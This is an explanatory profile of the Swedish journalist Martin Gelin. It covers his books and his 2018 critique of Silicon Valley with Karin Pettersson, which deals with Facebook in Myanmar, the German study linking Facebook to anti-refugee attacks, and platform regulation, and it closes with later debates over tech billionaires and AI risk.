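# Martin Gelin on Silicon Valley, Its Billionaires and the Politics of AI

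## Who is Martin Gelin, and how did a political correspondent come to cover Silicon Valley?

Martin Gelin is a Swedish journalist and author who reported on the United States for more than twenty years, mostly from New York. He became US correspondent for the newspaper Dagens Nyheter in 2011. Most of his books are about American politics, covering presidents, candidates, the Republican Party and the country's history of racism. In 2018 he published a book on a different subject with Karin Pettersson, who had run the opinion desk of the Stockholm tabloid Aftonbladet for just over seven years. *Internet är trasigt* (*The Internet Is Broken*) examined half a dozen Silicon Valley companies and their part in a worldwide crisis of democracy. Several of these companies run platforms, which are online services such as Facebook or YouTube that distribute what others publish and decide what each user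 sees.

### Career and present post

Gelin has worked as a journalist in the United States since 2001, according to *Den amerikanska högern*, the Swedish book service BookBeat's page on his study of the American right. He had therefore been there for about ten years when he got the correspondent's job. Dagens Nyheter is a national morning paper from Stockholm with a liberal editorial page. *Hans Bergstrom*, Project Syndicate's author page for a former editor-in-chief of the paper, calls it Sweden's leading daily newspaper.

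He has also written a good deal in English. The Portobello Bookshop's *Martin Gelin*, an undated author biography, says he has written for outlets including the New York Times, the Guardian, Foreign Policy, Slate, the New Republic, Boston Review, Granta and Harvard's Nieman Lab, and has been interviewed by broadcasters including BBC, CNN and NPR. His English-language pieces tend to deal with the right and its ideas. Gelin (2019), in *The Misogyny of Climate Deniers*, discussed research on why right-wing men so dislike the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Boston Review's *Martin Gelin* lists two essays. One asks why the French novelist Michel Houellebecq, a favourite of right-wing extremists, appeals to so many on the left. The other is about "corporate autocracy" in the United States, which the magazine's summary treats as a political creation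 only a few decades old and therefore reversible.

Two of his books, the one on the American right and *The Internet Is Broken*, were finalists for the August Prize, Sweden's best-known book award. The Portobello Bookshop also credits him with the Stockholm Prize and the Johan Hansson Prize, and says that his work has been translated into seven languages and that he has lectured at Columbia, New York University and the University of Hong Kong.

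Gelin has left New York and moved back to Europe, but it is unclear whether he remained the US correspondent of Dagens Nyheter after the move. On 25 November 2024 the bookseller Adlibris (2024) reviewed a new book in which he explains the decision to leave, and a reader's review from July 2025 on LibraryThing's *Martin Gelin* describes the same return. Neither review names a city. Quartz's *Martin Gelin*, which credits him with six books, and Boston Review both place him in New York. Both are out of date, and magazines and booksellers rarely date their author biographies. Library Journal's *The White Storm*, a review of a book from January 2025, still calls him the US correspondent of Dagens Nyheter, but Library Journal may have followed the publisher's author note.

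### The books

These are Gelin's books, except for a New York guidebook he wrote with the journalist Eva Wisten and a second guidebook about the city's food. The English titles in quotation marks are literal translations.

- *Det amerikanska löftet* ("The American Promise", 2009) follows Barack Obama to the White House. Gelin spent two years travelling the country for it. The reviewer in *Martin Gelin's America, part I* (2010), a blog post on the first two chapters, thought him a good observer of social settings and found as much in the book about American society as about the candidate.
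- *Den amerikanska högern* ("The American Right", 2012) is a book of reportage on the conservative movement.
- *Barack Obamas kompromisser* ("Barack Obama's Compromises", 2013) collects articles from 2006 to 2013, so Gelin was writing about American politics at least five years before Dagens Nyheter made him its correspondent.
- *Den längsta kampen* ("The Longest Struggle", 2016) is about Hillary Clinton, who lost the presidential election that November. Gelin (2016), in *Den längsta kampen*, opens with a foreword headed "From Seneca Falls to Selma to Stonewall", after three landmarks in the American struggles for women's, Black and gay rights.
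- *The Internet Is Broken* (2018), with Karin Pettersson.
- *Hotet mot demokratin* ("The Threat to Democracy", 2019), with the emeritus professor Erik Åsard, covers the return of right-wing populism in Europe and the United States. According to BookBeat's *Hotet mot demokratin*, the two also ask how wise it is for the left to compete with the right at populism.
- *Imorgon är jag långt härifrån* ("Tomorrow I Am Far from Here", 2024) is the farewell to the United States that Adlibris reviewed, about 130 pages of memoir and political observation.
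- *The White Storm* (January 2025) is a history of racism in American democracy. Simon & Schuster's *White Storm* summarises the thesis: every advance by Black Americans has met a white backlash in proportion to it, either as violent extremism or as a flight from the commons. The publisher quotes several Swedish newspapers in praise of the book, which suggests an earlier Swedish edition.

The 2012 book is the best guide to what interested Gelin before technology did. BookBeat, describing a 2018 reissue, says the book traces a continuous line from the conservative radicals of the 1960s to the right-wing populism of the present. That description is partly hindsight. The reissue is billed on its cover as going from Nixon to Trump, and Gelin wrote a new foreword for it that ties the history of the right to the 2016 election. The original, whose subtitle was about the Republicans' revolution and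 the future of the United States, came out before Trump's populist revolt, as Carlson (2022) points out in *The Right*, a review of a later history of American conservatism. In 2012, Gelin saw a movement growing more radical and was convinced that the roots of the change went back decades.

Gelin also reported by spending time with the people he wrote about. The book includes lobbyists in Washington, Christian families in the South, libertarians in Las Vegas and an armed citizens' group on the Mexican border. A LibraryThing reader also mentions Tea Party supporters in the country's poorest state and Mormons in Utah. The historian Lars Trägårdh, reviewing the book in the newspaper Sydsvenskan, liked Gelin's refusal to write in black and white and his wish to understand why so many young Republicans were enthusiastic. BookBeat quotes that review on a sales page, where positive reviews are to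 be expected, but the praise is specific and fits the method Gelin later used in California.

### The turn to technology

Gelin explains the change of subject in his half of the foreword to *The Internet Is Broken*, which he wrote in the summer of 2018. (Pettersson wrote the other half.) He begins just after the 2016 presidential election, at a New York university where historians, editors and political scientists had gathered to discuss the crisis of democracy around the world. Some blamed the injustices of the global economy, others blamed migration and climate change, and someone proposed natural cycles of order and chaos going back to the beginning of civilisation. Nobody mentioned the internet. Gelin thought that national or economic explanations could not connect events in countries as different as the Philippines, Hungary, India and the United States, and that the group had missed,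 or at least underrated, part of the story.

Gelin's interest began before the 2016 election. He writes that he had already spent the previous few years looking into the internet's effect on society. A scene in the first chapter supports this. It takes place in the spring of 2015, more than a year before Trump won, in a conference room at Facebook's headquarters with the 26-year-old product manager in charge of the news feed.

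Gelin and Pettersson write in their foreword that by 2018 Gelin had been going to Silicon Valley regularly for several years, mostly for Dagens Nyheter but sometimes for slower, more exploratory research for the book. He rented small flats in Palo Alto and Cupertino and spent time with people from the industry at informal gatherings, conferences and lavish product launches. He wanted to learn what values prevailed inside the companies. At first, friends and colleagues asked why he was so critical of Facebook and Google, which seemed nice enough to them, but by the time the book went to press he no longer had to explain.

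Gelin came back with mixed impressions of the people and a poor one of the leadership. He writes warmly of brilliant people he met there and of idealists who work tirelessly to push their employers in a more ethical direction. It struck him early on that these companies had great power over world affairs but didn't openly discuss the responsibility that came with it. The most alarming warnings often came from employees. Having coffee with one of them, he writes, meant listening to small cries for help about lost idealism, an immovable bureaucracy and the suspicion of working for the wrong side. He compares them to people who join a venerable political institution and rush out a year later, disillusioned. The comparison is a political reporter's, and it shows that Gelin saw these firms as places where people hold power and ought to answer for it.

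A weakness of this evidence is that employees who agree to have coffee with a critical reporter are not a random sample of the workforce, and Gelin doesn't indicate in the foreword how many he met. Access to the companies was also poor. Pettersson reports in her half that they could not get an interview with Google through its Swedish office, and she and Gelin both complain of secrecy. A critic would say that Gelin heard mainly from disappointed employees. Judging by the foreword, he would answer that the companies left him few other people to ask.

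Gelin used to be an enthusiast. Not so long before, he writes, he had shared the perhaps slightly naive dream that the internet would strengthen democracy, improve journalism and widen political debate. He thinks he would probably not have become a correspondent for Dagens Nyheter without the new digital platforms, which let him report on American politics faster and in more detail than established media had done. He eagerly took up each new one as a chance to do better journalism. He doesn't say which platforms he means, and their role in getting him the job is his own guess, but the dates fit. He was writing about American politics by 2006 and got the post in 2011, in the years when blogs and social media were opening political reporting to people without a big newspaper behind them.

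Pettersson had held much the same hopes. She had imagined large numbers of people working together on journalistic investigations, and old hierarchies giving way. She became disillusioned through the daily hatred and threats she received while running Aftonbladet's opinion desk, and then a year of study at Harvard and MIT, while Gelin's disillusionment came from his reporting. In 2018 he still wrote that the internet had begun as something beautiful and could become so again, but he no longer trusted the people running the companies. He thought the romantic view had been understandable ten years earlier, but that there was no longer any excuse for believing Silicon Valley's leaders when they promised to repair what they had broken.

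As a former believer in Silicon Valley, Gelin has some credibility as a critic because he knows its appeal. But his change of mind is also a story he tells about himself, and by his own account he told it after opinion had already shifted his way. The foreword gives readers no way to check how enthusiastic he was in 2008 or 2011. His trips are better documented, because the book includes reporting from them.

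### Four terms from the wider debate

In 2018 Gelin was writing about companies and their executives. The debate over Silicon Valley has since expanded to include the political and moral beliefs of its founders and investors, and some of the debate's terms do not appear in his foreword.

The *tech right* is a loose name for the technology founders and investors who support right-wing politics in the United States, many of them allied with Donald Trump. They disagree among themselves on some issues, such as immigration.

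*Effective altruism* is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its supporters have paid for malaria nets and AI safety research.

*Longtermism* is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders argue that future people matter morally as much as present ones and that there could be far more of them.

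An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and advanced AI are the usual examples.

Longtermism, effective altruism and worry about existential risk are somewhat distinct, though critics sometimes treat them as one ideology. Longtermists have an obvious reason to worry about existential risk, and many of them came out of effective altruism. But plenty of effective altruists work only on poverty today, and a person can fear extinction simply for the sake of people now alive. A founder's support for Trump also doesn't show what they think about the far future.

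## What did Gelin and Pettersson argue about Silicon Valley and democracy?

*The Internet Is Broken* came out in Sweden on 8 October 2018. Gelin and Pettersson argue that a few California companies now control how news reaches people in much of the world, and that their leaders refuse the responsibility that comes with this control. They say governments should regulate the companies because the companies have failed to regulate themselves. The two wrote the chapters jointly, so only the views in Gelin's half of the foreword can be attributed to Gelin alone.

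The book was one of many similar titles published around that time. In the Swedish left-wing weekly Flamman, a reviewer of *New Dark Age*, another disenchanted book about technology, grouped Gelin and Pettersson's book with Jamie Susskind's *Future Politics* as works on the same theme.

### Power without responsibility

In their joint chapters, Gelin and Pettersson treat Facebook and Google as regulators. In *Google, Facebook, and the Crisis of News and Democracy*, an excerpt that Harvard's Nieman Reports published in English, they write that a handful of privately owned companies decide what appears in the world's news feeds, and that these companies are likely to put their owners and shareholders ahead of citizens in the countries where they operate. Pettersson writes in her half of the foreword that this matters for politics because social media create feedback loops in which the angriest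 people drown out the rest, and propagandists have become good at using those loops to steer the public mood and the choice of topics.

Pettersson (2019) later took this further without Gelin in *The trilemma of Big Tech*, arguing that a society can have any two of democracy, dominant platforms and a business model that rewards anger, but not all three. A small platform that rewarded anger would do limited harm. She proposes breaking up the duopoly of Facebook and Google or putting legal safeguards around the business model.

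Gelin's half of the foreword focuses more on the people in charge. He contrasts the worried employees he met with leaders who, he writes, showed a striking arrogance and an astonishing lack of openness in their dealings with users and the press. His examples come from the weeks when the book was going to press. Google had been caught developing a censored search engine for China. Facebook was defending the right of Holocaust deniers to use its platform, and Twitter was doing the same for the conspiracy site Infowars. He also finds it telling that many Facebook and Google managers forbid their own children to use products they call harmless.

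One of these examples was out of date before the book went on sale, because Twitter banned Infowars in September 2018. The ban supports Gelin's argument in one way, since it followed weeks of public outrage, but it also shows that the companies' leaders could be persuaded to change their minds.

Pettersson writes that social media alone cannot explain the crisis of democracy or the advance of the far right. She argues that the new technology works together with changes in the economy, norms and social structures, but that it has to be a central part of the analysis. Gelin also says that the internet and social media are neither the only nor the main explanation, but he thinks an account of how they contributed is missing.

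This position is sensible, but it makes the thesis hard to test. The countries in crisis have the internet in common, as Gelin noticed, but so do countries where democracy is doing fine. Sweden has Facebook and YouTube, and Gelin and Pettersson call it one of the world's most stable democracies. So the internet alone can't explain the difference, and the argument has to be about what it does under particular conditions. Gelin names one such condition in the foreword, the sudden arrival of social media in societies that previously had neither the internet nor well-functioning news media. The first chapter is about such a country.

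### Myanmar

Gelin and Pettersson open their first chapter with the violence against the Rohingya, a minority of just over a million people in Myanmar's Rakhine province, because UN investigators had named Facebook as an important catalyst. After Rohingya militants attacked three police stations, the army and then local people turned on Rohingya neighbourhoods with killings, rape and arson. By the spring of 2018 more than 700,000 Muslims, most of them Rohingya, had fled to Bangladesh.

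The year before the massacres, Facebook had started working with the state telecom company MPT to give millions of people in Myanmar free access to a very limited internet, on which Facebook was one of the few usable services. According to the book, the number of people online then rose from 2 million to 30 million, and for most of them the internet meant Facebook. Gelin and Pettersson go too far in crediting the company with the fact that people in Myanmar were online at all. Foreign phone companies had entered the market in 2014 and the price of a SIM card had collapsed, so millions were getting connected anyway. But Facebook did become the place where nearly everyone talked, which is enough to support their argument.

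According to the chapter, extremist Buddhist groups and the military police worked together to spread invented stories about Muslims on Facebook, with fabricated pictures and videos. Some radical groups searched the platform for politically active Rohingya, who then became targets. The authorities also ran campaigns to get Rohingya users suspended when they tried to document the violence or organise an escape. A company that removes posts when enough users complain can end up silencing the victims, and stricter moderation would not automatically have helped them.

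Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN's independent fact-finding mission, told a press conference that social media, and Facebook in particular, had played a decisive part. Yanghee Lee, another UN investigator, feared that Facebook had turned into a beast. Gelin and Pettersson write that the UN found a marked increase in violence and murder due to activity on Facebook, but in the milder words they quote, Darusman described a marked increase in anger and conflict among the public. Anger can lead to murder, but the army had its own weapons and chain of command, and neither the quotation nor the chapter shows how many of the killings would have happened without Facebook.

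The book makes a stronger case that Facebook was responsible than that it caused the violence. It says that Mark Zuckerberg had been warned a year earlier that this could happen, and that human rights groups began pressing the company as soon as the violence picked up in 2016. Facebook promised to take the warnings seriously. It worked with local media to teach people how to tell true information from false, studied the language of extremists and banned posts with certain slurs against Muslims. But it had no office in the country, and none of its leaders spoke publicly about the approaching disaster. The month the first reports of genocide reached Western media, Adam Mosseri, a senior Facebook manager, told a conference that he didn't think humanity would, in the long run, regret spreading the internet to more people.

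Gelin and Pettersson do not think Zuckerberg wanted any of this, but they write that the outcome was avoidable and that political and commercial decisions at headquarters led to it. Facebook came close to conceding the point in November 2018, a month after the book appeared, when it agreed with a report it had commissioned that it had not done enough to keep people from using the platform to incite violence in Myanmar.

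### The man who ran the news feed

The chapter then moves from Myanmar to the 2015 interview at Facebook's headquarters, where Greg Marra, the news feed's product manager, tries to avoid a question about social responsibility. He says his job is just to give users what they want. Marra wears a purple hoodie and trainers, and seems not to understand why people describe him as the most powerful person in news.

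He had told the New York Times much the same half a year earlier, saying that Facebook's engineers tried not to see themselves as editors because users had chosen their own friends and pages and knew best what they cared about. Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, called this a lie in PressThink's *Facebook's phony claim that "you're in charge"* (2014). He argued that anyone who works on the code knows how much judgement goes into it, and that the overriding rule of the design was to maximise the time people spend on the site. Rosen agreed with Marra that the engineers weren't editors in one sense, since they did not pick the day's most important stories as a front-page editor would.

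Marra may have been quite sincere rather than evasive. An engineer who believes that the ranking only reflects users' wishes will see little sense in a question about his own responsibility. Part of Gelin and Pettersson's complaint about Silicon Valley's leaders is that this belief was so convenient for them.

### The study of attacks on refugees in Germany

In his half of the foreword, Gelin writes that two British researchers had found a very clear connection between Facebook use and attacks on refugees in Germany. Attacks had increased by 50 percent, he writes, in places where Facebook use was considerably higher than the national average. He took this from the New York Times, which had just published it. Nieman Lab's *Is there really data that heavy Facebook use caused…erm, is correlated* (2018) quotes the Times report that attacks rose by about 50 percent wherever Facebook use per person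 reached one standard deviation above the average.

The researchers were Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, whom DW's *A new study suggest that Facebook fuels hate crimes* (2018) correctly described as German scholars at the University of Warwick. They had posted a first version of their study in December 2017 and revised it until 2020. The May 2019 draft, *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019), sets out the design in full.

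The study covers 4,466 German municipalities over 111 weeks, from January 2015 to February 2017, and 3,335 incidents. Two thirds of these were damage to refugee homes, and there were also 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. Facebook would not supply figures on local use of the site, so as a substitute Müller and Schwarz identified the 93,806 people who had been active on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party. They found a public place of residence for 39,632 of them. To measure how heated the national mood was each week, they counted the posts on the same page that contained the word for "refugee".

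They then multiplied the two measures and tested whether the product predicted attacks. They gave each municipality its own constant, to account for lasting differences such as a strong local neo-Nazi scene, and each week its own constant, to account for events that raise the number of attacks equally everywhere. With these controls, attacks rose more in tense weeks where more people used the AfD page. From a calm week to a heated one with about 123 more posts about refugees, the gap between two cities one standard deviation apart in AfD-page use grew by 0.013 attacks per 10,000 asylum seekers. That is about 35 percent of the average, which is 0.038.

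This correlation could still have some other local cause, so Müller and Schwarz looked at weeks when people could not get onto Facebook, using eight large outages of the site and 313 severe local internet failures. The link between heated weeks and attacks disappeared during the outages. They also assigned 313 fake outages at random, repeating this 500 times, and 97 percent of those rounds produced a weaker result than the real outages.

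The objections came within days of the newspaper story. In Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that a shock such as the mass harassment of women in Cologne on New Year's Eve could have increased both angry posts and attacks. That is a good objection to a simple chart of posts and attacks over time, but a weaker one to a model with a constant for every week. Cowen also scorned the paper's second measure of Facebook use, the number of people active on the page of the chocolate spread Nutella. Müller and Schwarz had included it to capture ordinary users with no interest in the far right. They could locate 21,915 of these users, about five per municipality. Schwarz replied in Euronews (2018) that no measure would ever be perfect and that they would have used municipal data if any had existed.

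Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* relayed a different worry from the MIT statistician Dean Eckles, that every robustness check in the paper supported the thesis, whereas a good paper should push its analysis until it fails. The outage test looks especially fragile because, at the sample's average rate, one would expect only about two attacks in 313 municipality-weeks, so the result depends largely on the absence of one or two attacks. Cowen noted that even if the effect is real, it could mean that attackers used Facebook to organise, as they might once have used the telephone, and not that Facebook had made anyone more hateful.

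The paper did pass peer review. Müller and Schwarz (2021) published it in the Journal of the European Economic Association, concluding that social media can help spread violent crime by carrying extreme views to more people. They had never claimed that Facebook creates such crimes "out of thin air", as they put it in the 2019 draft.

Gelin's sentence does not describe the paper's findings well. According to Techdirt, the latest draft had already cut the 50 percent to 35 by the time the New York Times ran its story. More seriously, the estimate concerns extra attacks during heated weeks in places with more users of a far-right page, and Gelin turned it into a general rise wherever people use Facebook a lot. The paper's estimate for the whole country, which Cowen thought should have come first, was that the effect drove a tenth of all anti-refugee violence. A tenth would still be a lot of violence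 for one company to contribute to, but it is much more consistent than Gelin's figure with the foreword's caveat that the internet is not the main cause.

### The case for regulation

In the autumn of 2017 Richard Gingras, Google's vice president for news, came to Stockholm to present a subscription service to Swedish media executives, who wanted to talk about something else. Peter Wolodarski, the editor-in-chief of Dagens Nyheter, said that Nazis were using YouTube to harass journalists and asked when Google would remove such material. Gingras grew irritated and answered that the law is the law and that Google could not judge what was real journalism.

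Gelin and Pettersson argued that this answer missed how the Swedish system works. Swedish law permits almost everything, and the press has added a voluntary code of ethics that governs what newspapers print. The code gives readers some protection while keeping legislators out of journalism. Right-wing propaganda sites follow the law and ignore the code, but on Facebook and Google they look like serious newspapers. A company in California that goes only by the law therefore removes half of the system, perhaps without noticing.

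Gelin and Pettersson admire the self-regulatory Swedish code because it keeps the state out, yet they end up calling for the state to step in. The excerpt doesn't address this tension. The likely explanation is that a voluntary code works only among people who accept it, and that the platforms had shown no sign of doing so.

Maria Ressa, the founder of the Philippine news site Rappler, told Gelin and Pettersson that she was fighting both President Duterte's propaganda and Facebook, which took no responsibility for the threats and lies that trolls spread about her staff. When Facebook fails to act in the global south, she said, people die. India had shown that a government could refuse Facebook. The company offered to fund Free Basics, a free but limited mobile internet, and India's telecom regulator banned it for violating net neutrality, the principle that a network should treat all services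 alike. Myanmar had accepted a similar offer. The contrast with Myanmar is limited, because Gelin's foreword also lists India among the countries where social media led to violence. The ban kept Facebook from controlling access to the internet, but people could still spread rumours online.

Gelin and Pettersson then describe two European measures, without endorsing either in detail. A new German law required platforms with more than two million users to examine complaints about illegal content within 24 hours or risk a fine of up to 50 million euros. In France, President Macron had proposed that platforms disclose who pays for political content and that judges be able to block paid posts with misleading political information. Gelin and Pettersson concede that regulation is never easy to get right, and they base their case on the record of the companies that were already doing the regulating.

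### The free-speech objection, and what became of the rules

The usual objection is that a company facing large fines will delete too much. Tech Policy Press' *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France and Sweden* reports a study in which most of the removed comments were legal. The researchers could not determine whether the platforms, the page owners or the users themselves had deleted them. Sweden also had no equivalent of the German fines, so fear of fines can't be the whole explanation. Still, the objection applies more strongly to Gelin and Pettersson's argument than to the German law, which dealt with content that was already illegal. They complained that Gingras would not look beyond the law, and a government that demanded companies do so would be asking them to suppress lawful speech.

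Jeff Jarvis, an American journalism professor, suspects the motives behind books and articles of this kind. According to a review in Democracy Journal, he thinks newspapers exaggerate the evils of Silicon Valley because Google and Facebook took their advertisers, and that the alarm encourages rules that stifle conversation online. Jarvis was not writing about Gelin and Pettersson, but the description fits their position because both made their careers at Swedish newspapers, and the editor who confronted Gingras was Gelin's own boss. Their background is a reason to check their numbers, as with the German study, but it doesn't change facts such as whether Facebook had an office in Myanmar.

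There is now some evidence on the German law's effects, partly from the same economists. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) found that posts became less hateful, that people used the moderated platforms more, and that hate crimes against refugees fell by 1 percent for each standard deviation of exposure to the far right online. This last effect is small, but it is in the direction Gelin and Pettersson would have hoped for. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) recommend clear, narrow rules based on existing law, so that nobody can fairly call them censorship. Their proposal is more cautious than one modelled on Swedish press ethics.

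France passed its law in December 2018 and limited the judges' powers to the three months before an election. Germany repealed most of its own in 2024 to make way for the Digital Services Act, which is the European Union's main law on platforms in 2026. The act sets no 24-hour deadline. It requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content and to give users reasons when they remove something. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and public debate, and give approved researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The first fine, 120 million euros against X (formerly Twitter) in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a deficient archive of advertisements and the company's refusal to let researchers see its data, rather than for hate speech. Müller and Schwarz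 had used the Nutella page because they too could not get the data they needed.

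## What has Gelin said since about tech billionaires, their ideas and AI?

Gelin has not followed *The Internet Is Broken* with another book about Silicon Valley. It is unclear what he thinks of Elon Musk's AI ambitions, longtermism, effective altruism, OpenAI and its chief executive Sam Altman, or the regulation of AI. He may well have discussed some of these in Dagens Nyheter, or on Swedish television and radio, where he regularly comments on foreign affairs, according to The Portobello Bookshop. He does not necessarily agree with other critics of Silicon Valley.

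### Tech leaders and Trump

Gelin did write an article about tech leaders and Trump in June 2017, more than a year before the book. In *The Technology Giants Put Their Principles to One Side*, published in Dagens Nyheter, Gelin (2017) described a White House meeting at which the heads of Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon praised the Trump administration. The White House had invited a dozen chief executives to join an informal new body, the American Technology Council. Gelin concluded that the leading technology executives were now getting behind Trump and had put their liberal principles aside to do business with the government.

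It was too early to say that the tech billionaires were getting behind Trump. In February 2017, Apple, Google and Microsoft backed a court challenge to his ban on travellers from several Muslim-majority countries. Musk left Trump's business advisory councils at the start of that June over his decision to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement. In January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts.

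Gelin's explanation of their motives is more plausible. The council's job was to modernise the government's computer systems, and several of the participating companies sold such systems. But after an earlier meeting with Trump, Apple's Tim Cook told his staff that the way to influence policy was to take part in the argument. He may have been sincere, and a company that boycotts an elected government is not obviously behaving more democratically than one that advises it.

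Gelin's 2017 explanation, that tech executives wanted government business, still works for those such as Cook, who went to Trump's second inauguration without having campaigned for him. It explains much less about people on the tech right in 2024 and after, who wanted Trump to win. Musk spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars on getting Trump elected, far more than anyone needs to spend to stay on good terms with a president. Walker (2026), in *The shifting politics of Big Tech*, reviews Jacob Silverman's book *Gilded Rage*, which attributes the shift in tech politics to libertarian beliefs, culture-war grievances and ambitions for cryptocurrency.

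### From platforms to soft power

Gelin's newest book, *Mjuk makt* ("Soft Power"), came out in Sweden in November 2025. An English edition, *Rules of Attraction*, is planned for 2026. Soft power is a country's ability to influence others with its culture, ideals and policies instead of force or money. In *Author talk*, an announcement from the Stockholm School of Economics, Gelin says that authoritarian states invest enormous sums in culture, communication and propaganda, while democracies often see soft power as a luxury they can no longer afford.

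Technology comes into this as a tool of foreign policy. Mohrbooks Literary Agency's description of *Rules of Attraction* for foreign publishers mentions the US Congress hearings on the Chinese-owned video platform TikTok, alongside China's ban on Korean pop music and Nigeria's campaign to recover artefacts from colonial powers. In 2018 Gelin and Pettersson blamed companies for letting propagandists exploit their platforms. In the 2025 quotation Gelin blames authoritarian governments for what they spend and democratic ones for what they neglect. The two complaints are compatible but call for different remedies, since regulating Facebook would not give a democracy a better cultural policy.

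### Warnings of catastrophe

Some critics of Silicon Valley argue that talk of AI catastrophe serves the rich, because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from the harm they already do. It would be unfair to attribute this argument to Gelin, but a reader who shares his distrust of tech leaders might naturally go on to accept it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is a good example of someone the argument doesn't fit.

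Häggström (2025), in *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI Is Humanity's Most Fateful Question"), a talk given in Lund, said he respected the case for other issues, such as climate change, but had come to see the handling of AI as the largest and most urgent. He is critical of the AI companies and has compared OpenAI's 2023 release of GPT-4 with the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion. In both cases, he points out, a reassuring safety assessment also called for further research, and the people in charge went ahead anyway.

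Asking who funds a warning is reasonable, because money can affect which risks get studied and publicised. But the source of funding doesn't settle whether the warning is true, and Häggström's independence doesn't show that the danger is as great as he thinks. The size of the danger depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them.

People in AI ethics mostly study present harms such as discrimination, while people in AI safety tend to worry about losing control of more powerful systems. The suspicion between these two groups of critics goes back to at least 2022. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a talk that year by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just started a year of safety work at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that he had until recently thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing, but had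 since learned that the communities "despise each other". In July 2026, Häggström (2026) suggested in his newsletter, *Crunch Time for Humanity*, that the deepest disagreement about AI may be between two views of what makes it dangerous, rather than between optimists and critics.

Tech billionaires are also divided. In *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates Over His Claim*, Terzo (2026) reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates warned that AI could kill a billion people, and that Sacks, an investor and Trump adviser, responded by disputing that regulation could work. Anyone who thinks fear of AI serves the rich has to explain why a rich investor with influence in the White House argued against that fear.
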